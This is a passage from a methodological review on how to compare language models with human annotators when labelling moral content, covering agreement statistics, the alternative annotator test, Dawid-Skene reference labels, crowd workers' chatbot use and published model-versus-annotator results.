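Take a yes-or-no question, three annotators and a model. Each of the four is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two annotators give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong:

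0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

The majority is wrong only if at least two annotators make a mistake on the same scene, so it is right more often than any one of them:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.939

The model matches the majority when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85 × 0.939 + 0.15 × 0.061 = 0.807

A paper could report that the model agrees with people 81% of the time, while people agree with each other 74.5% of the time. The model would seem more accurate than the annotators, although it is exactly as accurate as they are. With five annotators, its agreement with people would rise to 83% without any change in the model.

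Scoring each annotator against the same majority label creates the opposite problem, because the annotator's own vote helped decide that label. In this example, each annotator would match the majority 87% of the time, and the model would look worse than people. A sound method removes one annotator's vote and compares both that annotator and the model with the remaining annotators. Here, both would agree with each remaining annotator 74.5% of the time.

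On the 500 items used by Machidon and colleagues, three leading models matched the human majority in 88.3% to 88.9% of cases, and the annotators agreed among themselves 88.1% of the time. A person may match the majority more often than annotators match each other, so these figures don't establish that the models reached the human level. If the annotators were equally accurate and made independent errors, another person like them would match the majority about 93% of the time. If all their disagreement came from items on which people are evenly split, that person would match it only about 88% of the time. The truth is probably in between, so the models may be level with a person or up to four or five points behind.

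The kappas are even harder to compare. The models' Cohen's kappas are between 0.849 and 0.857, while the human annotators' Fleiss' kappa is 0.755. Since the raw agreement is almost the same, the gap must come from the estimate of chance agreement, which works out to about 22% for the models and 51% for the human annotators. This may be because the calculation for the models pooled the answer options from all five parts of the dataset and the calculation for the human annotators did not.

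### What a fair comparison needs

People and models should label the same texts, because different sets may have different base rates or shares of hard cases. The sets can differ even within one dataset. For instance, a researcher might drop texts without a clear majority label when scoring the model but keep them when calculating how well people agree, so that only the people are tested on the hardest texts.

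The model and the annotators should also get the same instructions and answer options. If annotators could answer "unclear" but the model had to say yes or no, some of the disagreement would come from the difference in options. Machidon's group gave people and models the same rules, including to judge each scenario as stated and not to add hypothetical facts, and the models chose from the options on the annotators' sheets.

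Any score for agreement between a model and people should be reported with the same measure of agreement among people. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual annotators also disagree with the majority label, so even a person would not score perfectly against it. The highest score we can reasonably expect depends on the task, and unless we know that score, we can't tell whether an F1 of 0.6 is good or poor.

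Skorski and Landowska treat the model as one more annotator, score it the same way as the others, and report its percentile in the group. The percentile is easy to understand but coarse when the group is small. The Reddit comments had six annotators, so moving up or down one place changes a model's percentile by about 14 points.

Finally, each figure needs an interval that shows how much it could vary by chance. In the deception example, percentage agreement is based on all 1,000 scenes, and its 95% interval is narrow, from about 92% to 95%. Recall is based only on the 50 scenes that people marked, so its interval is much wider, from about 56% to 81%. Two models with recalls of 65% and 75% on those scenes could well be equally good.

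Researchers often use the bootstrap to get a confidence interval for kappa or F1. Many times over, they draw 1,000 scenes at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculate the measure. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. To compare a model with an annotator, they should score both on the same draws and calculate the difference each time, since some draws are harder than others. If many scenes come from the same game, drawing whole games is safer, because scenes from one game tend to resemble each other.

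### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures by itself tells a researcher whether to use a model in place of people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for that decision. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 randomly chosen texts. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each text, work out what share of the remaining annotators the model agrees with, and what share the left-out annotator agrees with.
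2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the left-out annotator's, and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the model's. A tie counts for both.
3. Use a paired *t*-test to check whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the annotator's rate minus a margin, ε. The margin reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
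4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

For example, suppose that annotators A and B label a scene deceptive, C does not, and the model labels it deceptive. With C left out, the model agrees with both remaining people and C agrees with neither, so the model gets the point. With A left out, A and the model tie because they each agree with B and disagree with C.

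The margin ε makes the test more lenient than the word "wins" suggests. If the model does at least as well as an expert on 85% of 100 texts, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 90%, the expert is closer to the other experts more often than the model is. But with ε at 0.2, the model has to beat only 70%, which it does easily. Passing therefore means the model is good enough given its price, and researchers who want to claim it is better than people should set ε to 0.

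Calderon and colleagues note that their basic test can fail badly when one answer is very common. Suppose three annotators label 100 scenes and all mark the same five as deceptive. A labeller that always answers "no" matches them on the other 95, so it does at least as well as each annotator 95% of the time. Even with the strictest of the suggested margins, it only has to beat 90%, so it passes against all three.

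To correct for this, they weight each scene by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that the five deceptive scenes together count as much as the 95 others. The rate for the labeller that always answers "no" then falls to 50%, and it fails the test. By their formula, the 100 weighted scenes provide only as much evidence as about 19 equally weighted ones. Anyone testing a model on a rare moral feature should use the weighted version and collect many more scenes than the usual 50 to 100.

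The test also needs annotators who have each labelled many texts, ideally at least 30. Large moral datasets often don't meet this requirement, because many online workers label only a few items and some datasets omit who gave which label. *AltRA-Test*, from an overlapping team, removes the requirement. It repeatedly draws texts and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The model passes if alpha with the model, plus a small margin, is higher than alpha without it in at least 95% of the draws. The default margin is a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − α).

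This version also works better for rare features, because alpha corrects for chance agreement. If alpha among three people is 0.50 and the base rate is 5%, replacing one person with the labeller that always answers "no" would lower alpha to about 0.24, far below the minimum of 0.45 set by the margin.

Omar and colleagues checked the test on a set of images with known correct labels. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a correct answer, but weaker evidence that it works for moral labels, where there may not be one. Their experiments also include Scruples, a collection of moral judgements about real-life anecdotes. Alpha among people on Scruples was 0.38. It rose to 0.45 with a label from Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell to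 0.08 with one from a small Llama model.

If a model passes the test, a researcher can use it instead of recruiting another annotator from the same pool, for the same question and kind of text. The result does not carry over to other questions. In one of Calderon's datasets, about skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape. A model that passes on physical harm could likewise fail on deception, so each label needs its own test. A new prompt or model version also needs a new test.

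The result also depends on who the annotators are. Careless annotators are easy for a model to match, so both groups of researchers ask for agreement among the annotators to be reported with the test result, and Omar's group advises against running the newer test if alpha among people is below 0.2. A model can pass by following the majority while disagreeing with a minority. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all annotators were pooled, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

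Neither test can detect mistakes that the model shares with the annotators. If every annotator misses a lie told in flat, neutral language, the model's score doesn't fall when it misses the lie too. A model that correctly labels the lie scores below every annotator on that scene, because the original test gives its highest possible score to a model that always reproduces the majority vote.

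## What counts as the correct label

To score a model or an annotator, a researcher needs a reference label for every text. In some fields, an independent test can provide the reference, as when a biopsy of a skin lesion provides the label for a photograph of it. No such test exists for whether a tweet expresses a concern for fairness, so researchers build the reference from people's labels. They can do this in several ways, and the choice can determine whether a model scores higher or lower than people.

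### How far the annotators disagree

If annotators nearly always agreed, every method would give much the same reference labels. The table uses the PABAK values that Skorski and Landowska report to show how far annotators are from that level of agreement in the three large collections.

| Texts | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Any moral content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
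| Reddit comments | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| News passages | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The 0.52 for authority in tweets means two annotators gave the same answer about 76% of the time. Annotators agreed on care in the news passages only about two-thirds of the time. Agreement on tweets and Reddit comments is lowest for the broadest question, whether a text has any moral content. The perfect score for news passages on that question is an artefact, because the data contain only positive marks.

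PABAK tends to be higher for rare categories, so some of the higher scores overstate how well the annotators agreed. But in the tweets, sanctity scores lower than care even though it is rarer. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) reports sanctity in 9% of the individual annotations and care in 20%. Rarity can't explain sanctity's lower score, so the Twitter annotators probably did find it harder to agree on.

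### Five rules for fixing the reference

| Rule | The reference label is "yes" if | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | more than half of the annotators said yes | Most annotators get most texts right, including the hard ones |
| Any annotator | at least one annotator said yes | People overlook things but seldom imagine them |
| Expert | an expert says yes | Expertise brings a person closer to the right answer |
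| Leave one out | most of the others said yes, once the person being scored is removed | Enough competent annotators remain |
| Statistical estimate | the calculated probability of a true "yes" is above one half | Each text has one true answer, and labellers make their mistakes independently |

Suppose 30% of scenarios contain deception and three annotators read each one. Each annotator catches half of the true cases and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest. These rates are close to what Skorski and Landowska estimate for the average person in their data.

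Majority vote then finds only half of the deceptions, no more than a single annotator would, but it cuts false alarms from 10% to about 3%. Counting a feature as present if any annotator saw it finds 88% of the deceptions but wrongly flags 27% of the other scenarios. The false alarm rate rises with each additional annotator. Tweets in the Twitter corpus have between three and eight annotations each, so this rule is much looser for some tweets than for others. With eight annotators like these, it would flag 57% of the texts that don't contain the feature.

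Skorski and Landowska argue that the strict majority labels that Bulla's group used leave out subtler moral content, while the any-annotator rule is too inclusive.

An expert's label avoids the counting problem but makes the reference depend on one person's reading. Skorski and Landowska asked an independent expert to review selected posts in which a model had found much more moral content than the annotators, and the expert sided with the model in most cases. In one published example, a comment calls somebody's conduct "immoral" and disrespectful, yet no annotator had marked it as moral, so people plainly do miss moral content. But Claude Sonnet 4 had marked this comment under all five foundations, including sanctity, on the ground that it treats a therapist's confidentiality as sacred. Another expert might well accept the harm label and reject the sanctity label. A review of posts chosen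 this way also can't reveal moral content that the model missed.

Leaving out the person being scored is fairer because their own vote then doesn't help set the label they are scored against. But it works badly with small groups. With three annotators, only two remain, and in the deception example those two disagree on 28% of scenarios, so those scenarios have no reference label.

### The Dawid-Skene model

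The usual statistical method for inferring the correct label is the Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979. It treats the true label as a hidden quantity and estimates how probable each possible label is from the labels each annotator gave.

1. Every text *i* has one true answer, *z*ᵢ. The share of texts whose true answer is *k* is *π*ₖ, which for a yes-or-no question is just the base rate.
2. Every annotator *j* has fixed error rates. *θ*ⱼ(*k*, *y*) is the probability that annotator *j* answers *y* when the truth is *k*.
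3. Once the true answer is given, the annotators' answers don't depend on one another.

The probability that the true answer is *k*, given all the labels *y*ᵢⱼ on the text, then follows from Bayes' theorem:

Pr(*z*ᵢ = *k*) ∝ *π*ₖ × ∏ⱼ *θ*ⱼ(*k*, *y*ᵢⱼ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results so they add up to 1. In one scenario from the example above, one of the three annotators reports deception and the other two do not.

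| | If there is deception | If there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Annotator who says yes | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Annotator who says no | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Annotator who says no | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.0375 | 0.0567 |

The probability of deception is 0.0375 / (0.0375 + 0.0567) = 0.40. Majority vote would label this scenario "no" and the any-annotator rule would label it "yes", but an answer of 0.40 preserves the uncertainty. A single "yes" is strong evidence here because these annotators rarely raise false alarms, and a "no" is weak evidence because they miss half of the true cases.

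In practice nobody knows the error rates in advance, so the method has to estimate them from the same labels. The classic procedure starts from provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each annotator departs from them. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability for every text, then uses the new probabilities to recalculate the rates. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing. An annotator who often disagrees with otherwise reliable colleagues ends up with less weight.

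Skorski and Landowska use a variant that adjusts all the quantities together and starts from weak priors. For a yes-or-no question, their prior amounts to expecting each annotator to be right about 80% of the time, and it counts only as much as two or three labels. Some prior of this kind is necessary because the labels would fit equally well if every correct answer were reversed and every good annotator were a bad one.

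### When the model being scored moves the reference

Skorski and Landowska add the language model to the calculation as one more annotator. Suppose the model correctly flags 90% of deceptions as deception, wrongly flags 20% of other scenarios, and flags the disputed scenario. The two products become 0.0375 × 0.9 = 0.03375 and 0.0567 × 0.2 = 0.01134, and the probability of deception rises from 0.40 to 0.75. If the model had not flagged the disputed scenario, the probability would have fallen to 0.08.

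The model being scored has therefore shifted the reference toward its own answer. The same happens when two of the three annotators answer yes. The probability that the correct label is yes is 0.86 without the model, 0.96 if the model also answers yes, and 0.43 if it answers no. Annotators like these split on 41% of all scenarios, and in every such case the model's answer decides the reference label.

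This is less circular than it looks, because a labeller with low error rates should influence our view of the right answer. A researcher who keeps the probabilities as they are, counting the disputed scenario as three-quarters deceptive, recovers the model's true rates of 90% and 20%, provided the assumptions hold. The distortion comes from rounding 0.75 up to a plain "yes" and then scoring the model against it. The next table shows how each rule affects the balanced accuracy of a typical annotator and of the model on the invented scenarios.

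| Reference | One annotator | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Majority of the three annotators | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Any of the three annotators | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| The other two annotators, where they agree | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Dawid-Skene including the model, rounded | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Majority vote and the any-annotator rule both rank the annotator above a model that is clearly better. This is partly because the annotator's own vote went into the reference, and partly because the annotators overlook half of the deceptions, so the reference omits many of them and the model is marked wrong for finding those. Under the any-annotator rule, the model also appears to find only 61% of the deceptions. Skorski and Landowska used that rule in an earlier study and found that models missed more than expected, which may have been partly an effect of the rule. With the Dawid-Skene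 method, their models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. They calculate those scores from the estimated error rates, which avoids the rounding problem.

More annotators reduce the model's influence. With ten annotators of the same quality, its answer would decide the label on about 14% of scenarios instead of 41%. Existing collections have far fewer annotators per text. Skorski and Landowska's totals give an average of 3.8 human labels per text in the Twitter corpus, 3.4 in the Reddit corpus and only 1.3 in the news passages. Although 654 people worked on the news passages, the language model still supplies half of the evidence on a passage that only one person labelled.

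Another difficulty with the Twitter corpus is that its 23 annotators fall into separate clusters with few or no tweets in common, as Ren and colleagues found. The Dawid-Skene model therefore has little basis for comparing annotators in different clusters, other than an assumed common base rate and, if a researcher adds one, a language model that has labelled every tweet. The common base rate is doubtful because annotators marked about 90% of the tweets in the hate-speech part of the corpus as non-moral.

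The most important assumption is that annotators make errors independently. They often make the same mistake because the text itself is hard. If all three miss a flatly worded lie, the calculation treats their labels as three separate pieces of evidence and puts the probability of deception at 0.07. Adding a language model's correct label raises this only to 0.25, so the reference label stays wrong.

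Language models share mistakes too. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, compared five commonly used models on two sets of subjective labels. Even after they controlled for one model's answer, other models' answers usually remained correlated. If a second model with the same error rates also answered yes to the disputed scenario, the calculated probability of deception would rise from 0.75 to 0.93, although the second answer might add almost no information. Skorski and Landowska avoid this problem by running the calculation separately for each model.

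### Disagreement as information

All five rules produce a single label and count annotators who disagree with it as mistaken. Researchers who favour data perspectivism think this is the wrong starting point for moral questions. As Ren and colleagues summarise the case, psychologists have found that people from different countries judge the same scenarios differently, and that moral interpretation also varies with social identity. If annotators disagree because they hold different values, their disagreement is part of what the study set out to measure, and an averaged label may describe nobody's view.

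The Dawid-Skene model can treat a minority's moral judgments as errors. Suppose ten annotators read about a man who eats his lunch on a grave, and the three who are religious see a desecration while the other seven do not. If this happens often, the method will assign the three a high false positive rate for sanctity and give their sanctity labels less weight. A language model that shares the outlook of the seven will then get a high score and be reported as more accurate than the religious annotators.

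This objection is strong for questions on which attentive people can differ, such as whether a nurse's lie to her patient was serious or excusable. It is weak for questions about what happened in the scenario. An annotator who says the nurse told her patient nothing false has misread the text. Even when a question allows for different judgments, some disagreement is error, because annotators get tired and click the wrong box. Researchers can try to separate these errors from real differences of judgment by showing people some of the same texts again a few weeks later. Someone who reverses their own answer was probably guessing, while a stable difference between two people is harder to dismiss as error.

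Ren and colleagues looked for such stable differences in the Twitter corpus. They started from BERT, a small language model from 2018 that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers. A standard classifier built on BERT uses those numbers to predict one label per tweet, regardless of who labelled it. They added an Annotator Layer, which adjusts the prediction for each annotator. They trained a separate classifier for each foundation to choose between virtue, vice and absent.

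The classifier has two versions. The simple one gives each annotator three numbers, one for each possible answer, and adds them to BERT's scores. For example, someone who marks harm readily gets a positive number for vice. This adds 69 numbers in total for the 23 annotators. The larger version reduces each tweet to 256 features and gives each annotator a full set of weights for them, so it can learn that a person responds to some kinds of content and not to others. The table gives macro F1, multiplied by 100, for predicting individual annotators' labels on tweets that the classifier had not seen in training.

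| Classifier | Authority | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Purity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 57.3 | 67.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 62.6 |
| Three numbers per annotator | 64.6 | 70.2 | 71.1 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 66.8 |
| Full weights per annotator | 71.3 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 70.0 | 72.9 | 72.8 |

The gain of about ten points is good evidence that the disagreement isn't random, because nobody can learn to predict random errors. The gains are largest for purity and authority. Annotators agreed less on purity, authority and loyalty than on care and fairness. Ren and colleagues connect this with psychological findings that people across the political spectrum endorse care and fairness, while fewer endorse the other three.

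It is less clear whether the layer has learned moral perspectives. The simple version predicted about equally well when the group replaced its learned numbers with counts of how often each annotator used each label. Ren and colleagues argue that the learned numbers contain more than this, since their sizes differ from the counts. But much of what the simple version captures may be how freely each person applied labels, which could reflect temperament or how they understood the coding guide. Different annotators also labelled different topics, so knowing who labelled a tweet provides some information about its subject. The group had no access to the annotators' politics or backgrounds, so it could not check the patterns against them.

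The layer did worse at producing one label for everybody. To get one, Ren and colleagues predicted what all 23 annotators would say about a tweet and averaged the predictions. The simple version did about as well as ordinary BERT trained directly on combined labels, but the larger version, which had to guess how people would respond to topics on which they had never labelled a tweet, did substantially worse. Ren and colleagues take this as a warning that a high score on combined labels can hide large differences between people, though they acknowledge that many applications need a single label.

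Some tasks need a single label. A benchmark that counts an agent's lies has to record whether each scene contains one, and a moderator has to leave a post up or take it down. Even then, researchers can publish the individual labels beside the combined one, or count a scene as 0.4 of a lie if two of five annotators saw deception in it. A fraction doesn't distinguish a scene that people argue about from one that most of them read carelessly, so it is worth keeping a record of which annotator gave which label.

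### When a chatbot writes the human label

Every rule for building a reference also assumes that the human labels came from people. Since 2023 there has been reason to doubt this for online workers, who earn more if they finish faster. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that a chatbot had helped with 33% to 46% of the summaries, though the sample contained only 46. In a larger test on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) put the figure at around 30% in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. Asking workers directly not to use chatbots and showing them the abstract as an image together cut chatbot use from about 28% to 16%.

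Some later reports are more alarming. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory contained answers evidently written with AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025 and flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. These figures are estimates, because they are based on whether respondents copied and pasted and on what they admitted. Many of the Mechanical Turk respondents had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some of them were not independent people.

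The best evidence on how often online research workers use AI to complete their tasks comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 workers by time. ChatGPT contributed to 1.00% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable rise over that period. About two-thirds of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases.

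These results contradict the common claim that AI-written answers are steadily replacing human ones, at least on Prolific. They are consistent with the earlier studies, which used a tedious writing task that a chatbot does well. Three-quarters of these workers also used other chatbots whose records Sehgal and colleagues did not have, so the 1% could be too low. It could also be too high, since everyone in the group used ChatGPT at least weekly.

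Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) insist in *Reply to Westwood* that programs that complete whole surveys without a person are a separate matter. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged as probably not human fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, and 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for that study and has not released its detection tool to outside researchers. One of Rothschild's co-authors works for Prolific.

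Most of this research concerns written answers, whereas moral labels are usually chosen from fixed options, which offers little protection against chatbot use. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included a rating, a choice or another fixed-form answer, and Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended text. Workers who use chatbots for the writing may also answer the other questions carelessly. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected chatbot users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others. Current chatbots answered the check correctly, so the suspected users who failed had perhaps answered it carelessly themselves.

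Both habits can make a language model look better than it is. Careless clicking lowers the human baseline. Copying raises the model's agreement with "people", and the usual check, how often annotators agree with each other, may not reveal it. With the error rates of the deception example, two annotators agree on 72% of scenarios and the model agrees with an annotator on 67%. If annotators copied that model's answers on 30% of scenarios, its agreement with them would rise to 77%, while their agreement with each other would stay within a fraction of a point of 72%. The model would then score higher than the people even though its answers had not changed. If annotators copied on only 1% of scenarios, the model's agreement with them would rise by about a third of a point.

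The Dawid-Skene model does not correct for copied labels, because they violate its independence assumption. If the single "yes" in the disputed scenario came from an annotator who had pasted in the language model's answer, the calculation would count that answer twice and give "yes" a probability of 0.75. Counting the answer once, along with the two people who said no, lowers the probability to 0.37.

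Zhang and colleagues propose a check for workers who copy a chatbot's answers, designed for fixed-form answers. The researcher asks a chatbot the same questions and groups them by its answer. Within each group, a worker gains credit for agreeing with another worker on the same question and loses credit for matching that worker's answer to a different question. Someone who only copies the chatbot gives the same answer throughout the group, so the gains and losses cancel out and the score stays near zero. The method works best when the researcher and the worker use the same chatbot. It is less reliable against someone who reads the scenario before deciding whether to copy.

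The three large moral collections probably don't have this problem, since all three came out before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It does affect anyone gathering new human labels for narrative scenarios. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, cite estimates that 30% to 90% of online responses may be compromised, and give this as one reason to test models without a human baseline. The direct observations on Prolific don't support figures that high. The paper's other reason, that good human labels are slow and expensive to collect, doesn't depend on how many workers use chatbots.

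## How models compare with human annotators

In a comparison covering more than 100,000 posts and news passages, language models from 2024 and 2025 missed much less moral content than the average annotator, but they usually also reported more moral content that was not there. Smaller studies have mixed results, and people did better in some. Most of this evidence comes from texts in which someone expresses an opinion. Few comparisons use stories, and most of those use very short texts or very few annotators.

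### The largest comparison

Skorski and Landowska tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on the tweets, Reddit comments and news passages of the three large collections. They used a version of the Dawid-Skene model to estimate error rates for every human annotator and language model. Averaged over the five moral foundations, the language models missed 19.4% of the texts that expressed a foundation, compared with 52.7% for people. The language models wrongly reported a foundation in 16.1% of the texts without it, compared with 10.1% for people.

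Skorski and Landowska describe the models' false positive rate as slightly higher than people's, which is true of the overall average but not in every collection. The table averages their published rates over the three models and five foundations, so its figures differ slightly from the totals they report.

| Texts | Annotators | False negatives, models | False negatives, people | False positives, models | False positives, people |
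|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 6 trained | 15.5% | 49.5% | 17.1% | 5.8% |
| Tweets | 23 trained | 18.2% | 50.6% | 18.7% | 8.5% |
| News passages | 654 online workers | 23.3% | 58.4% | 12.8% | 15.5% |

The models raised false alarms about three times as often as the trained annotators on Reddit comments, and about twice as often on tweets. They raised fewer than people did only on the news passages, where the annotators were online workers without long training. The overall average difference looks small because it includes these workers.

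The models' advantage on missed content is much more consistent. In all 45 combinations of model, foundation and collection, the model missed less than the average annotator. The difference was sometimes small, as when DeepSeek-V3 missed 36% of the Reddit comments that expressed fairness and people missed 41%. DeepSeek-V3 also missed almost half of the news passages that expressed sanctity. Claude Sonnet 4 missed only 7% of the tweets that expressed care, but it reported care in 36% of the tweets without it, compared with 7% for the average annotator.

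Skorski and Landowska combine the two error rates into balanced accuracy and rank each model among the annotators. A percentile of 100 in the next table means the model ranked first.

| Texts | Model | Any moral content | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 75 | 71 | 79 | 83 | 100 |
| Tweets | DeepSeek-V3 | 54 | 71 | 71 | 79 | 88 | 92 |
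| Tweets | Llama 4 Maverick | 42 | 63 | 71 | 75 | 79 | 96 |
| Reddit comments | Claude Sonnet 4 | 57 | 100 | 86 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| Reddit comments | DeepSeek-V3 | 14 | 100 | 43 | 86 | 86 | 100 |
| Reddit comments | Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 100 | 43 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| News passages | Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 97 | 91 | 78 | 75 | 84 |
| News passages | DeepSeek-V3 | – | 98 | 85 | 93 | 89 | 77 |
| News passages | Llama 4 Maverick | – | 98 | 88 | 91 | 92 | 86 |
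| News passages | GPT-5 mini | – | 81 | 76 | 45 | 46 | 49 |

The table omits "any moral content" for the news passages because that dataset contains only positive marks. On individual moral foundations, the three main models reached the 75th percentile or higher in 38 of 45 cases, which supports the claim that they typically rank in the top quarter.

### Where the models ranked lower

The models were much worse at judging whether a tweet or Reddit comment has any moral content. None of the three ranked above the 57th percentile in either collection. On Reddit comments, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick each ranked at the 14th percentile, which is last in a group of six annotators and one model. Llama's balanced accuracy on this question was 62%, compared with 75% for the average annotator.

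The likely reason is that the models were not asked directly whether a text was moral. They answered "true" or "false" for each of the five foundations, and a text counted as moral if any answer was "true", so one false alarm was enough to misclassify it. If false alarms on the five foundations were independent, Llama's error rates on Reddit would lead it to mark 66% of comments without moral content as moral, compared with 26% for the average annotator. The real gap is probably smaller, since a model's false alarms tend to fall on the same texts.

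If this explanation is right, asking the model separately whether a text has any moral content should help. This helped GPT-4 when Bulla and colleagues split the task into two prompts. A researcher who wants to know which scenes in a game have any moral content should therefore ask that directly rather than infer it from five separate labels.

GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, is the other exception. It did well on care and fairness in the news passages but ranked near the middle on loyalty, authority and sanctity, with balanced accuracies of 62% to 66%, compared with 62% to 64% for the average online worker. A researcher who chooses a small model to save money therefore can't assume it will rank above most annotators.

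*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), by the same two researchers, was less favourable to the models. It used the any-annotator rule and found that models missed more than expected. The choice of reference can therefore change the conclusion even when the same people run the tests.

### GPT-4 and the best annotators

Bulla and colleagues earlier compared models with six human annotators on Reddit comments about everyday moral life. They removed one annotator at a time, took the majority label of the others as the reference, and scored both the removed annotator and the models against it. The models are now old, but the study is still useful because it compares them with the best annotators as well as the average one.

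The table gives F1 scores for GPT-4 with two prompts. The average weights each annotator by how many comments they labelled. The best annotator may differ between foundations, and GPT-4's score in the last column covers only the comments that annotator labelled.

| Foundation | Average annotator | GPT-4 | Best annotator | GPT-4 on the same comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
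| Fairness | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Purity | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| All five | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

GPT-4 scored higher than the average annotator overall and came close to the best ones. If every annotator counts equally, GPT-4 scores 0.60 and the average annotator 0.57, which reduces its lead from seven points to three. Among the moral categories, care was easy for both people and GPT-4, while authority and purity were hard.

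The large gap on authority in the last two columns is weak evidence that a good annotator beats GPT-4. Every model's recall on authority is a multiple of one quarter, which suggests that only four comments were labelled as authority in the reference. The loyalty scores seem to depend on about 18 comments and the purity scores on about 14. The comparison also favours people because the best of six was picked after seeing their scores, and some of the best scores will be lucky.

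GPT-4 had a higher F1 than four of the six annotators at judging whether a comment has any moral content. The overall averages were 0.81 for GPT-4 and 0.84 for people, but they are distorted by one annotator, who labelled mostly comments without moral content and skipped most of the others. On the comments this person labelled, the annotator scored 0.67 and GPT-4 scored 0.20. Without this annotator, the simple averages are 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.82 for people.

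Bulla and colleagues had already removed many difficult comments by dropping those with a label from only one annotator and those whose annotators were unsure. This left 2,837 of 5,366 everyday comments, so GPT-4's lead applies to the clearer half of the material. They also interpret this lead cautiously. The reference is a majority of human labels, so a model can outscore a person by being closer to the typical judgment, without having any insight that the annotators lack.

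GPT-4 had an F1 of only 0.23 on authority in this study, while newer models reached a balanced accuracy of 83% on authority in the same Reddit collection. The models and reference labels differ, but the difference in measures alone could explain the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 16.5% of the comments that expressed authority and wrongly reported it in 17.2% of the others. If authority appeared in 3% of comments, those error rates would give a precision of 13% and an F1 of 0.23. In everyday conversations, most of the comments that newer models label as expressing authority may therefore still be false positives.

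### Events in the news and moralising in German

Other studies suggest that models do less well when the label depends on a wider context or a narrower definition. For *EMONA*, Lei, Miah and colleagues (2024) had four graduate students and one undergraduate, all doing research on language processing, label individual events in 400 news articles on US politics and other subjects. The annotators read each article in full and marked every word that named an event. They then decided whether the writer, or a person quoted, passed moral judgment on each event and, if so, chose one of the ten virtues and vices of Moral Foundations Theory.

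This is harder than labelling a tweet, because the judgment is often implied. In a report of Donald Trump's first speech as president, for example, the annotators labelled "talk" as cheating in a sentence announcing that the time for empty talk was over. They labelled "told" and "speech" as non-moral.

All five annotators labelled the same 25 articles, containing 3,194 events, and Lei and colleagues gave those articles to three models. The table shows the average Cohen's kappa for pairs of people and for pairs of one model and one person. These averages are directly comparable because both measure agreement between individual labellers.

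| Question | Two people | GPT-4 and a person | GPT-3.5 and a person | Llama 2 and a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this word an event? | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Does the event carry a moral judgment? | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Which of the ten kinds? | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

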